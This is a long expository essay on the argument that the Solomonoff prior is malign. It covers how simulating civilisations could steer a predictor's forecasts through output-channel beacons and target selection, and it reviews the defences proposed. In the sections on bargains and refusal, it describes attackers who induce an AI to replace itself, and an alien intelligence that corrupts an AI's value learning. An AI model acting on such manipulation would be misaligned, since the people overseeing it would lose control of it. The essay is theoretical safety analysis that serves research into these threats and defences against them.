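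A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares the manipulators' position to a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega makes its prediction by simulating you. When you control how you act, you also control what the simulation does, and therefore what Omega predicts. For the manipulators, the opaque box is the user's forecast, the million is influence over the user's universe, and the $1,000 is the resources they keep if they don't try to gain that influence.

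As before, B is the value of that influence, C is the cost of an attempt, and the user runs Q with the probability that the predictor gives it. Let F₁ be that probability if the agents decide to print a 1, and F₀ the probability if they decide not to. The attempt is worthwhile if

B(F₁ − F₀) > C.

In Newcomb's problem, B is $1,000,000 and C is $1,000, so a difference of more than 0.001 is enough. This means Omega needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

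The theories disagree about what belongs in F₁ − F₀. A causal agent counts only the difference that its act produces through a chain of physical events. An evidential agent counts the difference in what it should expect the forecast to be once it knows what it has done. Functional and updateless agents count whatever follows from their decision procedure giving one answer rather than the other. The size of these differences depends on how the user obtains the forecast.

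### When the user has the exact prior

Suppose that the civilisation with the two programs owns a device that gives exact values of M. No computer could do this, but with such a device the agents' decision and the forecast would be perfectly linked. If their programs have 1,000 times the combined weight of all programs that print a 0, the predictor assigns a probability of 99.9% to a 1 when the agents decide to print it and almost zero when they don't. Evidential, functional and updateless agents should all make the attempt unless the resources it takes are worth nearly as much as the prize.

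A causal agent also has to consider how the device works. If the device runs every program and collects the outputs, the agents' act is one of the causes of the forecast, so they have an ordinary reason to try to change it. If the device finds the outputs without running the programs, no chain of events leads from the agents to the user. The agents cannot tell which method it uses, so a causal agent that puts the chance of being run at 1% values the prize at a hundredth of its worth. It also runs the risk, raised by Cohen, that a false bit would end its world.

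*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that agents cannot simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. This objection applies only partly here. The agents can know that their own programs contribute to M(x1) without computing the prior, since that follows from the definition. But they could follow the user's history only until the device first gives an answer, because everything the user does in response depends on a number the agents cannot calculate. They might therefore influence an early decision but lose track of the user before a later one.

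Christiano mentions that reflective oracles could avoid this difficulty. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device themselves. Some of these questions would otherwise have no consistent answer, so the device sometimes answers at random. In a universe with such devices, agents and users could simulate one another. A critic replies that the agents might then be able to send only noise. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so the only stable outcome is for both players to choose at random. A civilisation and a user trying to outguess each other might end up in the same position. This is possible, but rock-paper-scissors players choose each move equally often because the game is symmetric. A user who often benefits from following the forecast is not playing a symmetric game against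 the manipulators, so the agents could end up choosing at random but favouring some choices over others, which would still give them some influence.

### When the predictor only reasons about the agents

Christiano mostly has in mind the user described earlier, who never evaluates the prior. The user's analysts, or an AI that works for them, try to work out by abstract argument what the prior would predict. They might conclude that it puts most of its weight on simple universes whose inhabitants would want the civilisation to run Q, and that it therefore predicts a 1. Christiano believes that someone who estimates features of the prior this way is vulnerable even in a universe where nothing uncomputable exists.

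Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies the theory of AI agents, defends this picture in the comments on Xu's post. A commenter, apparently Christiano, had objected that a system which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself makes terrible use of its resources. Kosoy answers that such a system never runs the attackers. It infers what they would do from a general theory of which universes are simple and what kinds of civilisation they produce. Christiano accepts that this is less wasteful, but still thinks it a poor way to learn about the world, because a system that reasons about other agents' reasoning could learn the same lessons directly.

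The link between decision and forecast is much weaker here. The analysts have never heard of any particular civilisation and consider each only as an example of a type. Nothing a causal agent does will reach them, so it doesn't try to influence the forecast. An evidential agent can treat its own decision as a sign of what similar civilisations decide. If the analysts are good judges of such civilisations, it should expect a higher forecast for a 1 when it finds itself printing one. A functional agent needs more than this correlation. The analysts must have reached their estimate by following, at least in outline, the reasoning that the agents themselves use. If they only guessed from a survey of motives, the agents' decision procedure could have given a different answer without changing the estimate.

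The agents' greater computing power could also break the link between their choice and the prediction. A civilisation able to simulate the user's history could simulate the analysts too and read their conclusion. An evidential agent that did this would gain nothing by printing a 1, whether the analysts had given it a probability of 99% or 1%, so it would not make the effort. Only an agent that behaves like the updateless chooser with transparent boxes would still print it, because a policy of doing so makes a favourable forecast likely. Analysts who understand this should expect attempts only from such agents, or from agents who cannot or do not read the conclusion.

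Christiano does not try to settle these questions, but he concedes that his argument depends on them. It requires a good enough correlation between what the agents do and what the user imagines them doing. If only a small fraction of agents reason in a way that responds to this correlation, the manipulators have proportionally less weight, and if none do, the argument fails. He expects many people to disagree mainly on this point. His own largest doubt about the argument is whether any sophisticated civilisation would have a motive to influence the prediction. He thinks this may depend on how much reasoning the predictor has time to do.

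As with rare motives, a small fraction may still leave the manipulators with an advantage. A weak correlation can also be enough if the attempt takes few resources. When C is a millionth of B, the inequality holds once the decision changes the forecast by one part in a million. But a predictor that knows only general facts about civilisations may not respond even that much to any particular way of reasoning.

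### When the predictor checks for commitments

Christiano also considers a user who, before estimating what the prior predicts, simulates the early history of some civilisations, or the behaviour of individuals or algorithms, to find out whether civilisations really commit themselves to manipulating predictors. The results inform the user's estimate. Christiano regards this as, in some sense, the most robust version of his argument, because it gives even a causal agent a motive to commit.

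The motive arises because a young civilisation cannot tell whether it lives in the full universe or in the user's simulation of its early years. If it is in the simulation, the user sees its public commitment to print a 1, which raises the forecast by ordinary cause and effect. If it is in the full universe, the commitment only obliges its descendants to spend resources on an attempt. If the civilisation puts the chance of being in the simulation at 1% and C is a millionth of B, committing is worthwhile when it would raise the forecast by more than about one part in ten thousand.

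The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when Omega predicts by simulation. An agent who follows causal decision theory has a reason to take one box if they might be the simulated chooser and care what the real one receives. Taking one box in the simulation causes Omega to put the million in the real chooser's opaque box.

A civilisation's commitment to manipulate the prediction may not last. After surviving for a billion years, the civilisation knows that it is not in anyone's brief simulation of its early history, and if it still reasons causally, it has no further reason to keep the commitment. The user sees only the beginning and must judge whether later generations can back out, so a declaration means little without a mechanism that binds them. The simulation must also run long enough for the civilisation to think of making the commitment. On Earth, 52 years passed between Solomonoff's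 proposal and Christiano's post, and a simulation that ended in 2016 would have contained the argument for manipulation but no commitment to carry it out.

The recommendations for agents who value the prize differ as follows:

| How the user gets the forecast | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional or updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the exact prior | Try only if somebody may be running your universe | Try | Try |
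| By reasoning about agents in general | Stay at home | Try if your choice is good evidence about a forecast you have not seen | Try if the forecast depends on reasoning like yours, even if you have seen it |
| By simulating early history | Commit early, and bind your successors | Commit early, and keep to it while the forecast is unknown | Commit, and keep to it without being forced |

A user who checks for commitments gives causal agents a motive they would not otherwise have. If most civilisations reason causally, a user who never checks has less to fear, but also has less evidence about whether manipulators exist.

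### The attack as a bargain

The user also has decisions to make, especially if the user is an AI that takes all its beliefs from something like the universal prior. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes how attackers in a simpler universe could exploit such an AI. They simulate its situation until the AI is almost certain that it is in their simulation. In the simulation, they make something wonderful happen if the AI replaces itself with another AI of their design, and something horrible happen if it does not. The real AI therefore replaces itself. The promised reward never arrives, but by then the new AI is in charge.

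Kosoy notes in the comments on Xu's post that this resembles an acausal bargain between the AI and the attackers. The attackers run the simulation because they expect the AI to respond to it, and the AI responds because it expects them to have set these terms, though neither has received a message from the other. She suggests that a decision theory that blocks such bargains might also block the attack.

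A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the attack as a bad trade, in which the user gives up a whole universe for a small share of somebody else's. Suppose the user thinks there is a 99.9% chance that it is in the attackers' simulation. Let V be what it would lose by obeying them if it is outside, and r the reward for obeying if it is inside. Obeying looks better whenever 0.999r > 0.001V, so r only has to exceed about a thousandth of V.

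Causal decision theory does not protect the user. One reply in the discussion says that a causal agent makes no trades with other universes and responds only to the universe it believes it is in. The commenter answers that attackers can influence the agent through this belief, even though it does not try to influence anyone acausally. If it believes it is probably in a simulation, it will obey whoever controls the simulation, because in the simulation its act would cause the reward.

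The reply makes two better points. The first is that running a trillion simulations does not give the attackers a trillion times the weight, because a program that picks out one of them needs about 40 extra bits to specify which, and this cancels the advantage of numbers. The second is that the user can learn from experience, since an unfulfilled promise counts against the hypothesis that predicted it. Learning from experience helps with small favours, but it comes too late if granting the first request is irreversible, and it does not work at all for some threats. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy, mentions a version in which the AI expects terrible consequences if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never discovers that the threat was empty.

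### Judging policies by their consequences

Christiano suggests a different defence. He argues that hypotheses about manipulators may dominate the user's predictions of its own experiences without dominating what the user values. A user should therefore be less exposed if it compares policies by their effects on everything it cares about, and uses induction only to find out how its decisions are connected to those effects.

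In the example of the two programs, suppose again that the manipulators' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, so that the predictor is almost certain of a 1. The civilisation cares about the next bit only because it wants to run Q in the worlds where a committee exists and would choose Q. If the manipulators only print a copy of the sensor record, their universe contains no committee and no civilisation that could run anything. The choice of what to run has no effect there, so these programs don't count in the comparison, despite their weight. The choice does matter in the world that the intended model describes, and the committee in that world chooses P.

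The manipulators can respond by making the choice matter in their own universe. If V is the value at stake in the user's universe and v is the value in the manipulators' universe that depends on the user's policy, the manipulators win when 1,000v > V. They could build a full simulation of the civilisation and reward its inhabitants for running Q, or promise to create happy people elsewhere in their universe if the civilisation runs it. A user who cares about happy people wherever they live will count these benefits. Judging policies by their consequences therefore deals with the misleading forecast but still lets the manipulators bargain with the user, who will accept bad terms if its prior overweights the manipulators' universe.

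The defence also requires the user to know what it values, and an AI that has to learn its values from data does not. One participant in another forum discussion considers an AI that infers human values from human behaviour, and an alien superintelligence called Mu that has strong reasons to simulate this AI. The participant agrees that an AI that already knew its goals could behave as though it were outside the simulation, because its choices matter much more there. But Mu can attack the way this AI learns its goals, by making it believe that the creatures it observes are "mumans", who act like humans but want what Mu wants. Christiano likewise accepts that the user would become vulnerable again if its values were defined by applying universal induction to its experiences, for instance to learn what a human wants.

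Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, judges policies in a related way. Its hypotheses describe the world and the computations that take place in it, rather than what one particular agent will observe. They therefore don't need what Kosoy calls a bridge rule, the long rule for finding the agent's camera and reading it. In terms of the lead defined earlier, this removes much of the burden on the intended model. Kosoy claims that manipulators would still exist but would no longer have an astronomical advantage. She also conjectures, without proof, that a user and an AI in the same universe who both reasoned this way would reach the same beliefs, so one could not believe it was in a simulation while the other did not.

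Christiano agrees that this removes one of the manipulators' advantages but doubts that it is enough. Kosoy had suggested combining her theory with a confidence threshold, which would make the AI stop and ask whenever hypotheses with a significant share of the weight disagree with its plan. Christiano notes that this rule fails once manipulators hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so a threshold can help only if the honest explanation is within about 30 bits of theirs.

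### Refusing to respond

A blackmailer gains nothing from threatening someone who never pays, so a person known for always refusing may receive no threats. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* applies this logic to manipulators, who will simulate the user's observations only if they expect the user to respond. If the user's decision procedure ignores their simulation, they have no reason to create it, so the user loses nothing by giving it a probability of zero. The commenter suspects that the whole problem may come from combining the prior with a poor decision theory, in particular a causal or evidential one.

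Others in the discussion object that every decision theory needs beliefs about the situation, and that those beliefs come from the prior. If the prior contains a manipulator, the user would just believe that most of its options will turn out terribly, without recognising this as blackmail. To discount that belief, it would have to believe that its beliefs were harming it, and this second belief would also come from the prior. The commenter replies that the user refuses when it reasons about what would follow from its own policy, but concedes that nobody has formalised this reasoning.

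The objection is strong where manipulators work by deception. In the example of the two programs, the civilisation runs Q because it believes that the committee will press 1, not because anyone has offered it a reward or threatened it. It could refuse to act on any forecast of a 1, but then it would be wrong whenever the committee really prefers Q. It could refuse to use the predictor for important decisions, which would remove the manipulators' motive, but it would then have to make those decisions without the predictor. Refusal works better against Kosoy's attackers, because they demand that an AI replace itself, and the AI can recognise that as a demand.

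Even then, the refusal deters only manipulators who know about it. If they can't tell which users will refuse, they will consider the average response. If one user in a thousand obeys, the expected prize is a thousandth as large, which may still justify the effort. Some agents may also have committed themselves to trying whatever the user does, or may be acting from confusion. Zero is therefore too low a probability for manipulation. If one civilisation in a million would imitate the record regardless, refusal reduces the manipulators' weight in the prediction by only about 20 bits.

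In the discussion of Mu, a reader defended refusal on different grounds, arguing that Mu can tamper only with the copies it simulates. On this view, an AI outside the simulation that rules out simulation hypotheses from the start will learn the right values, so Mu has no influence over it unless the AI gives Mu's possible actions some weight. The reader gave up this position after seeing that somebody would have to specify which hypotheses to rule out. A program that computes a universe containing a computer that runs an AI is not labeled as a simulation.

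Kosoy's theory contains one precise rule of this kind, although she introduced it to solve another problem. An agent that must consider that somebody may have started it a moment ago with invented memories cannot trust its memory, and so can never learn. In her interview with AXRP, she explains that her agents take responsibility only for copies with a continuous history. A copy counts if the universe has also run the agent on every earlier part of its sequence of observations and actions, and if the remembered actions are ones the agent would have taken. Sleep does not break continuity, because the sequence resumes where it left off. When the agent compares policies, it treats whatever a discontinuous copy does as an event outside its control.

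Under this rule, manipulators cannot influence the AI by starting a copy of it on the day of the decision and threatening that copy, because the AI ignores the copy's fate when it chooses. They have to run the AI from its first observation, which takes more computing time but adds no description length. A civilisation that has already simulated the user's whole history to find out which decisions matter may have done most of this work already.

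## How the agents would guess where their universe is read

Agents who try to steer the predictor have to choose where to write their message. The programs that compute their universe read it through different output channels, and the agents add weight to a prediction of 1 only through the channels they fill with the sensor's record followed by a 1. They aren't told which channels exist, but Christiano thinks they could guess well enough. Cohen's main objection is that they would know almost nothing about what their universe outputs, so they could not control it on purpose.

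### An output that nobody inside can see

Cohen uses a Turing machine with several tapes to explain the difficulty. A read-only input tape supplies random bits. The machine can read and write on its work tapes, moving in both directions. It can only write on the output tape, always moving the same way. Given the machine's internal state and the symbols under its reading heads, its rules determine what it writes, how its heads move and which state it enters next.

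The inhabitants' universe is a pattern on the work tapes. Everything in it, including every measurement and thought, depends on the contents of the input and work tapes and on the rules for changing them. Because the machine never reads its output tape, what it prints there has no effect on anything the inhabitants can observe. Even if one of the work tapes happened to hold a perfect copy of the output, the inhabitants would have no evidence that it was a copy.

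One machine might print the state of a particular cell, while another might run the same universe but print a 1 whenever the number of live cells is odd. The inhabitants live the same lives in both, so they can't find out by experiment which machine they are in. A programmer could write rules that give them true beliefs about the machine's output, but this would be laborious and make the program longer. Christiano agrees that this is impractical and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

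### Working through the ways to extract bits

Christiano's agents first learn the laws and initial state of their universe, then look for formal languages in which it has a short description. For each language, they consider how someone would extract a string of bits from their universe and how long the instructions would be. This gives them a probability distribution over output channels, in which channels with shorter instructions are more probable.

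Most of these channels are useless to the agents, either because they depend on things the agents can't control or because they have already printed a great many bits. The agents discard these and choose among the rest, considering how probable each channel is, how hard it would be to control, and what other civilisations are likely to do with it. Then they build the machinery needed to write the message there.

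*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example of a channel that agents could control but that wouldn't be worth controlling. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Humans could control this channel with a supply of iron and a rocket. But the program has to specify the Moon, iron and the calendar, so it has very little weight in the prior. Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, expects agents to use the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control.

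The agents can use several channels at once, and each one that carries the message adds to the message's weight. They have to choose only when two channels require the same matter to be in different states, as when one rule prints the state of a cell and another prints the opposite. Xu expects the rule that prints the state itself to be shorter. If it is one bit shorter, it has two thirds of the pair's weight, and agents who always write for it get all of that share. In his original post, Christiano suggested choosing at random in proportion to the weights, which would get only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 on average. He later agreed that agents who understood their situation well would do better to concentrate on the best set of channels.

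Christiano calls a deliberate signal of this kind a beacon, and he lists many forms it could take. The agents might run high-energy experiments to produce an interaction that has never occurred naturally, in case some rule prints a bit when that interaction happens. They might arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or use enormous amounts of energy to control a field at one special point. Most of these beacons presumably fail, but Christiano points out that any given program also probably doesn't print what any given camera records. The agents need their message to be printed by only a small fraction of the programs that contain them, as long as this fraction is larger than the fraction that print a particular camera's data.

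### A universe made of cells

To make the comparison concrete, Christiano supposes the agents' physics is the Game of Life. He doesn't think this is realistic, since the game is an unnatural physics for a short Turing machine to produce and is nothing like our own. But it shows how much a rule has to do to read an ordinary data file. A hard drive in that universe would be a huge arrangement of cells moving through the grid, and a rule would have to locate and decode it, much as the intended model does with the committee's sensor.

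A civilisation that knows it lives in the Game of Life can make the rule for reading its message much simpler. With very difficult engineering, it could make a single cell take the values of the message over successive steps. The rule would then only need to specify the cell and print its state at each step, with no decoding.

The agents can also choose a good cell to write to. Suppose the universe began with live cells in one small region and nothing anywhere else. That region is a natural reference point, and a rule can specify a cell inside it in a few bits. Infinitely many regions share a finite total weight, so each region's share must shrink towards zero as the regions get farther away. Cells close to the starting pattern are therefore better places to write than most others.

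The agents could also make many copies of the message. Suppose a rule searches for a certain kind of structure and needs extra bits to specify which one to read. Picking out one structure among a quadrillion takes about 50 bits. If the agents write the message on all of them, every choice gives the same output, so the quadrillion programs together have as much weight as one program that is 50 bits shorter. Christiano thinks the agents may win just by making the message take up a larger fraction of the interesting structures in their universe than the user's data takes up in the user's universe. If a random choice of structure would land on the message one time in a trillion and on the committee's sensor one time in 10^30, the agents would gain about 60 bits from this alone.

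They can also encode the same message in many ways at once, so that it can be read by very different kinds of rules. Xu adds that because weight falls so quickly with length, the agents might get most of the available influence by controlling very small regions of space.

### Channels that start too early or run too fast

The simplest rule for reading a cell starts at the first step, long before anyone is alive to control the cell. Xu treats this as part of a broader objection that agents may be unable to control the simplest channels of their universe. Most of our own universe is too far away for us to affect, so we may be unable to influence what most of the simple ways of sampling it would read.

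Christiano answers that the intended model has a similar problem. A program that computes the user's universe also has to specify a late point to start printing, because the committee's sensor doesn't exist at the beginning of time. The agents therefore need only a channel that is simple compared with other programs that reproduce the record.

Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so Xu considers a rule with a long delay hardly more complicated than one that starts immediately. A forum commenter worried that a start late enough for a civilisation to develop would take a huge number of bits to specify, but that is true only if the moment is arbitrary. The agents can list the delays that their language describes briefly and prepare for each one that still lies ahead.

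However, they have to get the moment exactly right. If they don't know when the reading starts, they could repeat the message in a loop, but a record of a billion bits has a billion points where the reading could begin, and only one of them is the first bit. Relying on luck would therefore carry a penalty of about 30 bits. The same commenter suggested that the rule could instead monitor one place and start printing only after a particular trigger pattern has appeared there. The civilisation can then produce the pattern whenever it is ready and follow it with the message.

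A good trigger has a short description but is very unlikely to occur naturally. A long run of zeros wouldn't work in the Game of Life, where a dead cell can stay dead for a long time. The first thousand binary digits of pi would be much better, since a short program can generate them but a thousand random bits would match them with a probability of 2^(−1,000). The agents can't know which trigger a rule uses, if it uses one at all, but they can try each likely candidate and send the message after it.

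Cohen doubts that channels of this kind are common. He expects most simple machines that produce intelligent life to start printing well before it appears, because otherwise the program needs cumbersome instructions for recognising when the inhabitants are ready. He estimates that a late start adds 18 bits to the program. Christiano would add bits to the intended model for its late start too, so only the difference between the two additions affects the forecast. A trigger could even take fewer bits to specify for the agents' universe than for the intended model, because the agents can produce whatever pattern is easiest to describe, while the committee's sensor came into use without any such signal.

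Xu also considers channels that are too fast for the agents to control. A rule could print a Game of Life cell at every step, and no civilisation could work out the next bit of the committee's record in a single step. It could calculate the bits in advance and play them back later, but there may be no machine that can set a cell to any chosen value at every step. In our universe, limits such as the speed of light could likewise prevent anyone from fully controlling some channels. The agents would then use the simplest channel they can control, perhaps one that reads the cell at long intervals.

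### Cohen's objection

Cohen argues that this whole search is mistaken because the rules for the output tape are independent of the rules for the work tapes. For every machine that writes a 1 on its output tape in a given situation, an equally probable machine runs the same universe and writes a 0. A place looks special to the inhabitants because of the rules for the work tapes, which carry no information about the output. Cohen therefore sees no reason to expect that controlling such a place will affect the output, and agents who did affect it could not tell whether they were sending a 0 or a 1.

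Cohen illustrates this with a small machine. It has ten internal states and reads one input tape and two work tapes, each of which shows a 0 or a 1. There are 10 × 2³ = 80 possible situations, and in each one the machine outputs a 0, a 1 or nothing. This gives 3^80 possible sets of output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If the inhabitants discovered that state 7 organises everything important in their universe, they still wouldn't know whether the machine outputs anything in that state. Cohen thinks that building a beacon amounts to assuming that it does.

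Intelligence doesn't help, because there is nothing to learn. Suppose that output rule i is the true one with probability pᵢ and that the agents act on it with probability qᵢ. Information theory sets a limit on how well they can do on average:

Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ ≤ Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The right-hand side is minus the entropy of the distribution, and the two sides are equal only if the agents' guesses match the true probabilities exactly. In the example, the agents can't do better than −127 bits, however clever they are. Cohen compares this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

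Cohen also argues that agents trying to sway a forecast should expect their output to depend on the most complicated features of their universe. They can affect the user's forecast only if their machine already has a lot of weight in it, which requires the machine to be one of the simplest that print those output bits. If the bits came from a simple part of their universe, a much simpler machine could have printed them. Manipulation would therefore require large and costly changes to things that everyone cares about. Cohen says that if he wanted outsiders to believe that virtue is rewarded or that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply, his best option would be to try to make these things true here. He thinks this would be very unlikely to work, and he doubts that the other 99.9% of inhabitants would let a few enthusiasts reshape society for this purpose.

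The argument about simple corners works for places the agents leave alone, but a place that is easy to specify can still have complicated contents if a civilisation has written something there. For example, a program that prints one cell near the starting pattern can print the entire record of the committee room if the inhabitants put it there.

### Comparing the best channel with one camera

Christiano accepts that the agents can't know exactly how their output works. But he points out that the symmetry between 0 and 1 also applies to the intended model. For every program that prints what the committee's sensor records, another prints the same record with 0 and 1 swapped. If the symmetry halves the agents' weight, it also halves the intended model's, and the ratio stays the same.

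The symmetry also doesn't make the agents as likely to send a 0 as a 1. Cohen asked whether agents who cared only about whether the next output bit was a 1 should be indifferent between all their actions. Christiano replied that they are trying to raise the probability of a whole string. Suppose the record so far is 0110 and the agents want the user to predict a 1. They write 01101, perhaps using one kind of photon for 0 and another for 1. If the channel reads the photons the other way round, it prints 10010. This doesn't match the record at the first bit, so the user has ruled out that program before the decision. The agents therefore can't influence the user through a channel that swaps the bits, but that channel doesn't push the prediction towards 0 either.

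Christiano also accepts the limit on guessing but thinks it supports his argument. If the agents can write to only one channel, the probability that they pick the right one is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is at most the probability of the most probable channel. They reach this maximum by always choosing that channel. The intended model depends on one particular channel, which nobody chose for its simplicity. So even if the agents will almost certainly guess wrong, they do better than the intended model in this respect as long as their best controllable channel is more probable than the rule that reads the committee's sensor.

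None of the 3^80 sets of rules in Cohen's example prints the data from a camera. Reading a camera takes many more internal states, so Christiano considers all the ways of extending a machine that runs a given physics to make it produce output. He supposes that a fraction 2^(−1,000) of these extensions print the data from a particular camera on Earth, and perhaps 2^(−600) print data about the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilisation could control. The agents' channel would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera. Both numbers are invented, so they illustrate the comparison but don't estimate the advantage.

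Cohen replied that two tiny probabilities count against agents who bet on a particular channel. One is the chance that camera number 12,041, for example, is connected to the output, and the other is the chance that the agents act on the belief that it is. This would be a serious problem if they had to choose one camera at random. But if they write the same message on every camera, the second probability is no longer small.

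Christiano argues that the agents can pick an output channel at least as well as the person who built the camera could, because a rule that prints what a camera sees is also a channel that somebody can control. The agents also have the advantage of deliberately trying to pick one. But he admits that they come later in history, in a larger world with more going on, so a rule such as "find something interesting and read from it" may find a camera on the young Earth more easily than a beacon in a universe full of other projects. He expects this effect to be small but calls his conclusion tentative. He also concedes that his original post overemphasized simple places compared with other kinds of channel.

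Cohen made concessions too. He accepted that some output rules need more extra states than others. He also withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant, since they can expect their output to be fairly simple to describe given their world. If they write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere, the output becomes slightly more likely to contain it. But he still thought this would give them very limited and imprecise control, no matter how clever they were.

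Cohen later estimated that a successful guess about a controllable channel would take 40 bits, with a range of 18 to 150. He lowered this to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, after Christiano suggested a program that searches many universes for deliberate signals. With such a program, the agents would not have to guess an arbitrary rule, but Cohen noted that it would need further instructions for combining or prioritizing signals if it found several, and for turning a physical object into a string of bits.

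Even 150 bits is less than half of the roughly 330 needed to pick out one cubic metre of our universe at one particular second. So if the agents' only rival were a program that located the committee's sensor by its position, Cohen's own estimates would favour the agents on this point. But he doesn't think this is the right comparison, because the agents also have to choose this sensor's data as the data to imitate. He would therefore add the bits needed to specify the sensor to the agents' total. Christiano calls the contest over channels a "blow-out" in the agents' favour and thinks that choosing whose data to imitate takes them relatively few bits.

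## How the agents would choose which predictions to influence

Even if the agents can print any record, they have to pick out the committee's from a great many others, and each bit needed to do that reduces their weight in the predictor's calculation. Christiano thinks they would need few bits, because they can ignore almost every data stream in every universe. Hardly any of those streams feed a predictor that somebody uses for an important decision. The weight the agents gain by ignoring the other streams is the anthropic update.

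### Drawing up the list

In a scenario Christiano describes in the comments on Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the agents sample civilisations at random and pick out the data that each one feeds to a universal prior. They give a data stream more weight if they would gain more by corrupting the forecast, and if the user's version of the prior favours the agents' own universe, because they cannot sway a predictor that gives their universe almost no weight. Agents with enough computing power could do this by actually simulating universes they care about and keeping only the important predictors. Christiano thinks they more likely would lack that power, and that their list of streams would come from billions of years of research.

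Let sᵢ be how often the sampling turns up stream i, vᵢ the value to the agents of corrupting the forecast there, and mᵢ the weight that the user's reference machine gives the agents' universe. The agents then imitate stream i with probability

sᵢvᵢmᵢ / Σ sⱼvⱼmⱼ.

Adding up these probabilities for all the streams that begin with a record x gives q(x), so q is a distribution over strings that describes what the agents try to imitate. Suppose that the sampling turns up only four streams, all equally often:

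| Data stream | Value at stake | Relative weight of the agents' universe | Share of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's sensor, on a machine that favours the agents | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Another committee's sensor, on a machine that doesn't | 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Weather data for a picnic, on a machine that favours the agents | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Weather data for a picnic, on a machine that doesn't | 1 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

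The agents practically ignore the second committee, although its decision matters to them as much as the first one's.

A reference machine can favour a universe as strongly as anyone likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a universal prior remains universal if you scale it down and give the freed weight to any single environment you choose. A prior that puts 99% of its weight on one simulated world can therefore be universal, though nobody would choose such a prior on purpose.

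### What it takes to match one record

The agents have to turn the list into output. They can use the reference machine's coin flips as a lottery and let the result decide which stream to imitate, or they can write different records to different output channels. Either way, only a fraction q(x) of their total weight ends up on programs that print x. Let a be the number of bits needed to describe everything else about the manipulators, including their universe, their output channel and their decision to try. Their weight on x is then 2^(−a) × q(x). If the intended model is ℓ bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ), so the manipulators outweigh it when

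a + log₂(1/q(x)) < ℓ.

If the agents sample civilisations by drawing universes from the user's own prior, picking the user's laws of physics takes them about as many bits as the intended model needs to state those laws, so these bits cancel. The agents still need *a* plus the bits to choose one stream among all those worth corrupting in the user's universe, while the intended model still needs to describe where the sensor is and how to read it. If the user's universe contains a trillion equally attractive streams, choosing one takes 40 bits. Locating the sensor to within a cubic metre and a second takes about 330. The agents then need fewer bits overall if *a* is below 290 bits plus the length of the rule for reading the camera.

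This is why Christiano thinks that having to choose targets puts the manipulators at little disadvantage. He measures the disadvantage by the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, and he expects that logarithm to be small.

The agents save bits overall only by removing streams that nobody would want to corrupt from their list of targets. Shortening the list arbitrarily doesn't help. Cohen considers manipulators who strike out all but one in 128 of their targets. Each remaining target then takes 7 fewer bits to specify, but there is a 99% chance that the committee's stream is no longer on the list. If many civilisations shorten their lists in different ways, about one in 128 will keep the committee's stream, and it takes 7 bits to specify one of those civilisations. Cohen makes a similar point about agents who live in a world like the user's and so know better which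 streams matter there. Specifying that they live in such a world takes as many bits as their knowledge saves.

Some records are too short to be worth imitating. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines someone using the prior to check a random number generator that produces 64-bit strings. The commenter doubts that an alien would want to bias the generator, and adds that a string has no meaning until somebody decides how to interpret it. The inequality gives a firmer reason. A program can always print a 64-bit string by containing it, which takes little more than 64 bits, so manipulators with an a of 100 could never match it. But manipulators could infer a good deal about the purpose of a billion-bit sensor record full of people discussing P and Q. In a 2018 clarification of Christiano's argument, Vlad Mikulik points out that when a record's ordinary description is long, a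 description of an agent, its values and its search for targets can be no longer.

### The average over all important uses

Christiano also gives a general argument that the manipulators will keep their weight as data accumulate. He defines q as the distribution of the records given to predictors whenever anyone uses the prior for an important decision. He says that no other distribution can predict these records better on average.

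To check this, score a distribution r by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the record that turns up. The claim is that

Σ q(x) log₂ r(x) ≤ Σ q(x) log₂ q(x).

This is the inequality that Cohen used to limit how well the agents could guess their output channel. It follows from ln t ≤ t − 1. Substituting t = r(x)/q(x), multiplying both sides by q(x) and adding up over all records gives Σ q(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ r(x) − Σ q(x). The right side is zero because the probabilities in each distribution add up to one, so the average of ln r(x) under q cannot exceed the average of ln q(x).

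Suppose a rival to the manipulators has a description of c bits and makes predictions r. Averaged over the important uses, the manipulators lead it by c − a plus the gap between the two sides of the inequality. That gap is never negative, so any rival with a longer description than the manipulators' must lose on average. Christiano guesses that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, the manipulators start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which means a is at most 20 or 30 bits. Few rivals could have a description that short.

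Even when q has the better average score, it can lose weight to a rival for some users. For example, q might give each of four important records a probability of 1/4, while a rival gives the first 97% and the others 1% each. The average score is −2 bits for q and about −5 bits for the rival. But for a user who holds the first record, the rival's weight grows almost four times as much as q's. If the two began with equal weight, the rival now has about 80% of their combined weight.

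An intended model is an extreme case of this. The intended model for the committee's sensor assigns a probability of one to that sensor's record and zero to every other record, so its average score over all important uses is infinitely bad. The committee doesn't penalize it for this, because they feed in only the record it predicts perfectly.

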